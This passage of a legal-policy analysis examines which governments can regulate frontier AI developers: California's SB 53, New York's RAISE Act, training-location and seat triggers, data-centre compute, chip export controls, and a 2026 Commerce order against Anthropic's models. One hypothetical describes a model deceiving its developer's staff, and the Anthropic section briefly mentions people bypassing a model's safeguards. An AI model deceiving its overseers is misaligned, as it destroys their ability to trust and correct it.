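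The Supreme Court of California's *Pavlovich v. Superior Court (DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc.)* (2002) sets out three conditions:

- the defendant purposefully took advantage of the benefits of doing something in the state;
- the dispute arises from, or relates to, its contacts with the state;
- it is fair to make the defendant answer there.

D would find it difficult to contest jurisdiction over the model it sells in Los Angeles. *Pavlovich* quotes an earlier decision under which a court has jurisdiction when a company's contracts with residents involve "knowing and repeated transmission of computer files". Selling API access is very similar. *Sullivan* also observed that a company doing business in many states ordinarily has to know and follow each state's law.

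D has a better argument about a second model it uses only in Singapore. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover all of its frontier models, but a dispute about the Singapore model has little to do with sales in Los Angeles, so the second condition may not be met. The attorney general could answer that the framework is a single document and that D's Californian customers rely on it. Both positions seem reasonable.

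The facts of *Pavlovich* resemble an open-weight release, in which a developer posts a model's internal numbers for anyone to download. Matthew Pavlovich led a project whose website posted the source code of DeCSS, a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. He had been a student in Indiana and later moved to Texas. An industry association based in California sued him there over trade secrets. The court held, by four votes to three, that California had no jurisdiction over him. The website was open to anyone, but it sold nothing, and there was no evidence that any Californian had visited it. Pavlovich would have had to aim his conduct at the state, and it was not enough that he knew or should have known that the code could harm Californian industries.

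Most developers of frontier models would have more contacts with California than Pavlovich did. It would help the attorney general establish jurisdiction if a company advertised its open model to Californian businesses, sold them technical support or gave them a commercial licence. A company that only uploads the weights to a public website outside the United States has a much stronger defence, although a court might distinguish *Pavlovich* if the company knew that thousands of Californians were downloading the model.

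A state's courts may also lack jurisdiction over a developer if only its customers deal with the state. *Pavlovich* repeats the US Supreme Court's rule that the "unilateral activity" of a third person does not create jurisdiction over the defendant. If a Tokyo company builds E's model into an app and sells the app in Los Angeles, the contact with California is mainly the Tokyo company's.

### New York's scope clause

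New York's legislature left less for judges to interpret. Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the Act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...", and any one of the three is enough to meet this condition.

Deployment is a market-placement trigger. D meets it by selling access to customers in New York, wherever it trained the model. Development is close to a training-location trigger. It covers a model that a company trains in Buffalo and sells only in Asia. Operation covers a model that runs in New York even if its customers and training site are abroad, as when a Singaporean company rents servers in Buffalo to answer requests from Brazil. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, which says the law applies to developers who make their models available in New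 York, is therefore too narrow.

The Act defines "deploy" but not "develop" or "operate". If three researchers in Brooklyn write training code for a run in Malaysia, their company has arguably developed the model "in part" in New York, and the clause sets no minimum share. It's also unclear whether a model operates where the chips are, where the user is, or both. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the Act, which might settle these questions before anyone goes to court. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the agency in charge of California's law has no comparably broad power to make rules.

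The scope clause applies to each model separately. If D sells one model in New York and uses another only in Singapore, the Act applies only to the first. This avoids the problem in California, where a large developer's framework has to cover all its frontier models.

However, the duties for a model within the Act's scope also cover what the developer does with it abroad. Suppose a sale in New York brings D's model within that scope. If D's engineers in Singapore use the model to write code, D must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

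Section 1425 also doesn't specify who has to deploy or operate the model. If E's Tokyo customer sells its app in Manhattan, E's model is arguably deployed or operating in New York, even though E has never dealt with anyone there. The European Commission treats a developer in that position as outside the AI Act if it has clearly excluded the Union market, but the RAISE Act has no such exception. E's better defence would be that New York courts lack personal jurisdiction over it. Those courts don't have to follow *Pavlovich*, but the constitutional requirement of minimum contacts applies to them too.

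The Act does not cover a model before deployment if a company develops and operates it entirely outside New York. D can therefore train a model in Malaysia without having any obligations to New York for that model. As under the AI Act, D still has to prepare before release, because its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments.

The exceptions favour local institutions. The Act exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York and the work of Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. A university in Toronto that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers would not qualify.

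### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

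For foreign sellers, this is the closest either American law comes to an explicit condition of market entry. It gives the state a contact, as the AI Act gives the Commission an authorised representative, but the contact doesn't have to be in New York and is responsible only for receiving official inquiries.

The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus any unpaid share of its costs. A full year without one would cost D $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.05 per cent of its revenue. The attorney general may also be able to seek a larger penalty, since Wiley lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations punishable by up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

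The daily penalty seems to apply only to large frontier developers, though it is untidily drafted. The penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from those developers. Read alone, however, the penalty's reference to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the Act does not define, might seem to include smaller companies.

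### Duties without penalties

The main civil penalties in both laws also apply only to large frontier developers. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster notes that these are a tenth of the limits in the original Act. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the New York penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers, but section 1427 mentions only large ones.

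Suppose a Korean company, F, has no affiliates and $300 million in revenue. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access in Los Angeles and New York. F is a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If F fails to meet these requirements, neither state's attorney general can seek the main penalties.

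F is a plausible example because a young laboratory can raise enough money from investors to train a frontier model long before it earns $500 million a year. The revenue threshold spares companies that may struggle with the cost of compliance, but F's model could be as dangerous as a larger company's.

California might also be able to act against F under its Unfair Competition Law, which, according to *Sullivan*, "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them independently actionable. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could argue that selling a model without a transparency report is an unlawful business practice. F would reply that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large developers and that a court should not use another statute to undo that choice. Even if the state won that argument, the presumption against extraterritorial application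 also covers the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could use it for sales in California but probably not for an unreported incident in Korea.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are an exception to the gap. They let employees in safety roles sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers or violations, and a court can award attorney's fees. This may help F's staff in San Francisco but probably not those in Seoul. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules and expressly creates no right for private parties to sue.

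### Four cases under both laws

The table covers large frontier developers whose only connection with the state is the one described. "Clear" means the answer is in the statute's text, and "open" means a court would have to decide.

| Case | SB 53 in California | RAISE Act in New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains abroad and sells in the state (D) | Clear: it owes a transparency report. Open: whether the other duties cover its work abroad. | Clear: the Act applies to the model, and the developer must file a disclosure statement before selling. |
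| The developer trains abroad and uses the model only internally, outside the state (E is close to this case) | Open: the definitions cover the developer, but the presumption probably prevents the duties from applying. | Clear: the Act does not apply. |
| The developer trains in the state and sells nowhere | Clear: it owes a framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports, but no transparency report. | Clear: it owes the same, and must file a disclosure statement before development starts. |
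| The developer trains abroad and posts open weights that people in the state can download | Clear: posting the weights is deployment. Open: whether it counts as deployment in California, and whether a court there has jurisdiction. | Nearly clear: the Act applies once someone runs the model in New York. Open: whether the developer itself deploys there, and whether a court has jurisdiction. |

The last case is less certain under California law because SB 53 has no equivalent of "operating". When a New Yorker downloads the weights and runs them on a home computer, the model operates in New York on any ordinary meaning of the word, so section 1425 covers it. Section 1428 is narrower because it requires a disclosure statement only if the developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in the state. A developer could therefore need a safety framework under New York law without having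 to register.

Suppose D opens its API in Los Angeles and New York on 1 September 2027, the same day as in Paris. Under SB 53's definition, D became a frontier developer on 1 March, when it started a training run intended to pass 10^26 FLOP. The run reached that figure on 9 April. Until September, however, D only planned to sell in California, so the state had little basis for enforcing anything against it. By 1 September, D needs a published transparency report for both states and a disclosure statement in New York.

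In October, D's staff in Malaysia discover that the model has been deceiving them in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. D must tell New York within 72 hours, because the model is on sale there and the duty covers any incident involving it. It is less certain that D must also tell California within 15 days. But D has already written the report for New York, so it would gain little by going to court to avoid sending California a copy.

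Unlike a company that uses its model only internally, E has customers in other countries. Read literally, SB 53 therefore also requires E to publish a transparency report for releases in places such as Tokyo. The presumption against extraterritoriality should protect E here, since the training, sales and customers are all outside California. New York's scope clause excludes E's model more directly, as long as nobody brings the model into the state. But if E hires an engineer in Brooklyn to work on its next training run, it may have to file a disclosure statement before that work begins.

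## What would a duty tied to the place of training reach?

If the EU, California and New York each regulated only training within its own territory, none of them could regulate Developer D, which trains in Malaysia and sells in all three markets. They would probably also miss most of the largest American training runs, because the leading developers' biggest data centres are elsewhere.

### Where the computing power is

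The research institute Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Data centers* database covered 99 sites in late November 2026 and gives their capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The five largest sites are all in the United States, but none is in California or New York. The table shows one very large site for each of the five companies that Epoch AI lists as leading developers. Google's figure comes from a slightly earlier version of the database.

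| Developer | Group's head office | Large site linked to the developer | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Texas | Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI | California | Stargate, Abilene, Texas (owned by Oracle) | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic | California | New Carlisle, Indiana (owned by Amazon) | 818,000 |
| Meta | California | Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 770,000 |
| Google | California | Pryor, Oklahoma | 637,000 |

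Four of the five groups have their head offices in California, yet every site in the table is in another state. SB 53 is unlikely to be the reason, since work at Abilene, for instance, began in 2024, the year before California passed the law. A California duty tied to training within the state would therefore miss these sites even if no one had tried to avoid it.

The table doesn't prove where a company trained any particular model. Developers also use such sites to run experiments and answer customers' requests, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that their deals to rent capacity are often secret. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, and sites below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss.

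Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*, which relies on earlier Epoch data, puts the EU's share of the total at 5 per cent, against nearly 75 per cent for the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also estimates about 5 per cent, but for Europe as a whole. Much of that capacity is in the Nordic countries, and Norway is not in the EU, so the EU's share is lower on this estimate.

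These shares are a poor guide to how many frontier models a law would cover. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI computing capacity probably goes to work other than training frontier models. A territory with 5 per cent of the world's chips could host several frontier training runs in a year or none.

### How much of a data centre does D need?

D trains its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 120 days, or about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Epoch puts the theoretical peak of an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If D gets 40 per cent of that in practice, a reasonable assumption for a large run, it needs about 37,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 has 40 times as many. If D could use the entire site at the same efficiency, it would finish in three days.

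D's training run would need about 31 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power. DayOne Nusajaya, a site in the Malaysian state of Johor, has 473 megawatts for its computing equipment, so D would need to rent about a fifteenth of that capacity.

A run well above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP can thus fit in a data centre that Epoch might easily overlook. This makes the count less certain for smaller developers, some of which may well train in California, New York or the EU. It also means they could move their training to more places. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) studied nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found AI chips in 132 cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, across 33 countries. Regions in 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training.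 Some of these regions may be unable to spare 37,000 H100 equivalents for four months, but D needs only one that can.

The largest developers have fewer options for where to train, because very few places can host a run that needs a million chips. The largest run Epoch has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

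The EU's position could improve. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, describes plans for 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100 equivalents each and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. On the same assumptions, D's run would take about 175 days in the largest AI factory and 44 days in the smallest gigafactory. Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France. But this growth depends on relatively few projects. AI World counts 101 publicly known projects in Europe, and the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity.

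A European duty on local training would therefore cover more training in 2031 than it would today. But it would apply only to developers that chose European sites, the customers the new data centres need. A competitor could train in Texas and sell the same kind of model in Paris without being subject to the duty.

### Why training can move

A developer can train a model in a data centre far from its customers because nobody is waiting for answers during training. Once the model is running as a chatbot, users notice the delay if each answer has to cross an ocean several times.

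The developer doesn't have to own the data centre either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* notes that a computer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Several of them rent out capacity in many countries. To move its next run, a customer like D may only have to choose another region from the same supplier, if that region has enough free chips.

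A developer can also split one training run between sites. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange their changes to keep the copies consistent. Exchanging changes less often reduces the traffic between sites but can make training less efficient. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, propose that Europe use distributed training to combine data centres that are too small on their own. They recommend better fibre connections between sites and want the European AI Office to monitor the technique's development.

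Splitting a training run between countries would make a training-location trigger harder to draft. If an EU law covered models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on Union territory, D could stay below the threshold by doing 3 per cent of its run (9 × 10^24 FLOP) in France and the rest in Malaysia. The EU could instead count the whole run if any of it took place in France, much as New York's scope clause covers models developed "in whole or in part" in the state. But D could then leave France out and lose only 3 per cent of its computing power.

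### What holds training in place

Moving a training run between existing data centres is much easier than moving the data centres. Epoch estimates that a large AI site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, even D's 31 megawatts would cost roughly $1.2 billion to build, more than its annual revenue. A developer that has paid for a site, or signed a long lease on one, has a strong reason to keep using it.

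Electricity limits where companies can build new sites. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes from a model of data-centre returns that the time needed to power a site matters most, while energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. The World Economic Forum's *The AI race is becoming a race to power* (2026) warns that without reform in Europe, investment may shift to regions where power and computing capacity can grow faster.

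This suggests that not every training duty would drive developers away. If a few months' delay costs more than a difference in electricity prices, a developer might choose a place where it can start training quickly, even if it must write a risk assessment there. A licence that took six months to obtain would be a much stronger reason to leave.

Chips are scarce as well. Europe 2031 describes the supply chain as already near maximum output, so a developer can't count on finding a large block of unused chips abroad. Export controls also restrict where the best chips may go. The largest sites differ greatly in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, though it could still complete D's run within about two months.

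Security also limits where a developer can train a model. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, so the developer needs to trust the data centre's operator and the country where it stands, which rules out some cheap locations. The need for staff mostly limits where the head office can be, since staff can control a training run remotely.

These forces probably keep the largest training runs in the United States for now, but not in any particular state. Texas has 15 sites in Epoch's database, more than any other state, and a Texas duty on training would reach far more computing power than a California one. A federal duty could reach most of the world's largest sites. A training-location trigger suits jurisdictions that already host training, and the EU, California and New York host little of it.

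### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British copyright case shows what can happen when a claim depends on the place of training. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the photo agency Getty Images alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that at least some images from Getty's websites had been used in training.

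Stability is an English company, but much of the work on the first version of its model took place elsewhere. Researchers from a Munich university group developed it, using a dataset from an organisation in Hamburg. Stability gave two of them remote access to a cluster of Amazon computers outside the United Kingdom. British users could download the model or use it through a website that Stability also hosted abroad.

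Getty sued in January 2023, and Stability failed to get the training claim thrown out before trial. At the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped that claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The judge therefore made no finding about where Stability had trained the model or whether the training would have infringed British copyright.

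In a second judgment, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (December 2025), the judge formally dismissed the abandoned claims. She noted that Getty had pursued them to closing submissions "at vast expense". She also had the order record the circumstances so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on the claims.

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train abroad without British copyright law reaching them. This conclusion fits Getty's claim about copying during training, although the court did not have to decide the point. It is less certain for British copyright law as a whole, because Getty also had a claim that did not require training in Britain.

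That claim concerned importing the model. British law treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, so a court can apply a British standard to something made abroad once it enters the country. In effect this is a market-side trigger, because the claimant must prove that the article arrived in Britain but not that anyone made it there.

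Getty lost on this claim too. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that the court found the model's weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's pictures. Using infringing copies to make something else does not make the result an infringing copy. The trigger could have reached Stability even though the training took place abroad, but the claim failed because the rule covers only infringing copies.

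The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers might differ on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was to hear the case in November 2026. If Getty wins, British copyright law could apply to some models trained abroad when they are brought into the country, most obviously downloadable ones. A model that stayed on a foreign server and only sent pictures to Britain would be harder to treat as imported. The appeal doesn't cover the training claim, which Getty abandoned.

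Getty succeeded on part of its trade mark claim, over generated pictures that carried its watermarks. In the December judgment, the court refused Stability permission to challenge the findings of infringement, including those about activity in the United Kingdom. A claim about the model's use in Britain therefore partly succeeded, even though the claim that depended on training there failed in the same case.

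The case is only a rough guide to frontier AI laws. Getty was a private claimant that had to prove past events in court, whereas a regulator could require every developer to report the location of a training run before starting it. Reporting would remove much of the difficulty of proving where training took place, but it would not help against a developer that really had trained abroad, as Stability said from the beginning that it had.

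### A duty tied to the developer's seat

A legislature could instead regulate companies based in its territory, wherever they train. A British duty of this kind could have covered Stability's own training runs without evidence of where the servers were.

A duty tied to the place of training would be much more useful to California than to New York or the EU. California could reach four of the five groups in the table, including their training runs in Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma, while New York could reach none. The EU could reach Mistral, a French developer, but few others near the frontier. The World Economic Forum counts three foundation models (large general-purpose models) from Europe, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China.

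A seat-based duty also has advantages over one tied to the market, because it can apply before a model is released and even if the company only ever uses the model internally.

But the duty doesn't cover foreign companies, however many customers they have in the territory. If California relied on it alone, Anthropic would have to assess the risks of a model it sold in Los Angeles, while D could sell a similar model there without doing so. This would be unfair to Californian companies and leave Californians exposed to the same risks from D's model.

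The legislature also has to decide what counts as a company's seat. Many American companies are registered in Delaware but run from another state, so a test based on registration would give Delaware most of the power, while one based on the head office would favour California. Corporate groups complicate this, because a parent in one country can have a subsidiary in another do the training. Google DeepMind, for example, has its main office in London, but its parent is Californian.

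Companies can also change their seat. Oracle was based in California when the overtime dispute in *Sullivan* arose, but moved its head office to Texas in 2020. A test based on the head office is harder to avoid than one based on registration, because moving a real head office means persuading managers and researchers to relocate or work remotely, while changing the place of registration can be mostly legal paperwork. A young company with 200 employees could still move more easily than Google, and it could keep all its Californian customers after it left.

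### What this means for D and E

The table shows which governments could regulate the two Singaporean developers under each trigger.

| Trigger | Developer D | Developer E |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Developer's seat | Singapore | Singapore |
| Placement on the market | The EU, California, New York and anywhere else D sells | Only the places where E sells, which exclude those three |

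The EU, California and New York are connected to D only through their markets. If they had chosen either of the other triggers, they would have depended on Malaysia or Singapore to regulate a model that their own residents use.

D could also escape the other triggers while still selling to customers in Paris. Suppose it rents a data centre in Brazil to train its next model and moves its head office to Dubai. A Malaysian duty on local training would not apply to the new run, and a Singaporean duty on local companies would no longer apply to D. D would still have the same obligations under the AI Act as long as it sold the model in the Union.

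By contrast, Malaysia and Singapore could impose duties on E's training run even if E never released the model to anyone, which they could not do under a market-placement trigger.

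## Can control of computing power extend a training duty abroad?

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can attach conditions to training in another country, even if the developer has no office, server or customer in its territory. Only the United States has this control on a large scale. So far, it has used this power mainly to keep chips from China, and has not used it to make foreign developers assess the risks of their models.

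### From the chip to the developer

A few companies dominate the supply of AI training hardware. Nvidia, based in California, designs most AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest circuits. A government with power over any of the three can affect training almost anywhere.

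Suppose the US government wanted Developer E to write a risk assessment before its next training run in Malaysia. It could require a licence for chips going to the Malaysian data centre, and grant one only if the operator agreed not to rent large blocks of chips to any developer that hadn't written an assessment. The operator would write this requirement into its contract with E. If E refused, the operator would have to turn E away or risk losing its next delivery of chips. The United States would not need jurisdiction over E, because the legal duty would fall on the exporter and the operator, much as EU chemicals law places its duty on the importer.

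Some licences already carry conditions of this type. A January 2026 rule allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. The screening condition concerns who uses the chips, not how those users train models, but a licence could impose a safety requirement in the same way.

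Checking compliance abroad is harder. Under the export regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its officials may investigate and verify shipments in other countries but must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. The stronger sanction is to stop future deliveries, but chips that have already arrived keep working, so the threat matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs.

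### The foreign direct product rule

Many advanced chips go from a factory in Taiwan to a foreign buyer without ever entering the United States. American export law can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS has several versions of the rule. The one for AI chips works in four steps:

1. The item must be of a listed kind, such as a powerful AI chip or a computer that contains one.
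2. The item must have a specified link to American technology. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software, such as a chip-design program. Alternatively, a foreign factory may have made it with essential equipment that is itself a direct product of American technology. Testing equipment counts.
3. The seller must know that the item is going to a covered destination.
4. If all this is true, the item comes under American export law. The seller must then check separately whether the particular sale needs a licence, since many do not.

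Nearly every advanced chip passes the second step, because chip factories around the world rely on American tools and software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table of the rules as of August 2024, shows that the destinations covered by the third step then included certain groups of countries. For chips built into other equipment, they also included anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the third step to "any location worldwide". Those words were still in the regulations in April 2026, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

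The older headquarters test remains in force. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever those subsidiaries operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore can't receive the chips without a licence. Developer D has no Chinese parent, so it doesn't face this restriction.

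The Diffusion Rule also extended the direct product idea from chips to models, treating a model's weights as a product of the chips used to train it. If a developer trains a model abroad on chips subject to American export law, the weights come under that law too, as do versions that someone else later fine-tunes. The rule covers unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, so it would include the models of both D and E.

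This rule is the closest any American rule has come to asserting jurisdiction over a model because of how a foreign company trained it abroad. But it governs the transfer of the weights, and would not require E to assess or report anything during training.

### What a supplier can see

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is large enough for the developer's suppliers to notice. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days.

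The earlier estimate of 37,000 chips for D's run used the H100's peak rate in an 8-bit format, which is higher than its 16-bit rate. At the 16-bit rate, D's 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 8.7 million chip-days, or 72,000 chips for 120 days. A regulator that inferred the size of a run from the number of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of two because of the number format alone.

A chip supplier knows what was ordered, who the buyer is and where the chips will be delivered. It can tell that 30,000 chips are enough to train a frontier model, but not whether the buyer will train one, use the chips to answer customers' requests or rent them to someone else. If the buyer is a reseller, the supplier may not know who will use the chips.

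A cloud provider sees much more, including who pays, how many chips the customer has reserved together and for how long. It can also measure the chips' electricity use and the traffic between them, which can help distinguish a long training run from a chatbot service. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 2.9 million chip-days would cost about $140 million, and a customer spending that much would be unlikely to stay anonymous. From the number of chips and days, the provider can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. Here that is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, so the provider would know that the run might have passed 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it did.

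The provider usually can't see whether the developer has assessed the model's risks. Contracts and encryption may also keep it from seeing the customer's code and data. If a developer divides the run equally among three providers, each sees only 10,000 chips and a third of the computation. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly notes that developers can structure a run to stay below thresholds. Computing power is therefore a good way to find developers that may owe a duty, but it doesn't reliably show whether they have fulfilled it.

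### Attempts since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government about their training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. California and New York later adopted the same threshold. The duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. It applied whether or not the developer sold the model, but it would have been hard to enforce against a foreign company such as E. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

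The order also told the Commerce Department to gather information about foreign developers from cloud providers. In January 2024 the department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, report certain large training runs, and require their foreign resellers to do the same. If E had rented chips from an American provider, the government might have learned of the run without contacting E. The department had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked the order.

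The AI Diffusion Rule went further by combining worldwide chip licences with conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule offered access to large clusters of American chips to those who would accept safety and security measures. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also made it a warning sign for cloud providers when certain companies headquartered abroad ask for help training a model above the threshold.

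Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS promised a replacement rule and a regulation to formalise the rescission, but the replacement had not appeared by June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

That left a gap because BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, so a Chinese company that could not buy chips could rent them in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such access. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee,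 and the law firm Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June.

The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This is much weaker than the compulsory reporting the department proposed in 2024. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Congress was still debating chip controls in November 2026, when Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing Republican support for tighter ones.

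The Commerce Department itself acted on rented chips on 16 November 2026. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a new rule to block remote access to chips by Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities. The rule is interim, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

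This makes it harder for a Chinese company to train models on American chips abroad. But it bans access for some users rather than imposing a duty on everyone who trains models, and D and E do not appear to be its targets.

### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department had already applied export controls to models themselves. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension unprecedented. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch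 for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities.

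On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. DW reports that he then lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

This episode is weak evidence of power over computing. The order did not restrict Anthropic's chips or where and at what scale it could train. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon, which supplies computing power to Anthropic, reportedly raised the alarm. But Amazon is said to have done so by getting around a finished model's safeguards, which does not require owning chips.

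Legally, the order was an export control. Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. He used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rule-making. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad.

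It is doubtful that there was an export to control. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of such models typically stay on American servers, so users abroad get only remote access. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

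The government could reply that access lets a foreign company copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues by analogy that this possibility should not make access an export. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

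Rozenshtein suggests the order could also be justified because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. That is plausible for particular answers, but it hardly justifies requiring a licence for every question a foreigner might ask. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

The US government's power over a home company best explains the result. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, because its headquarters and much of its staff are in the United States. If D had received the same letter, Commerce could have done little about its Singaporean staff or Malaysian servers. Commerce would have had to threaten D's supply of American chips, and the case would have tested control of computing power only if it had done so.

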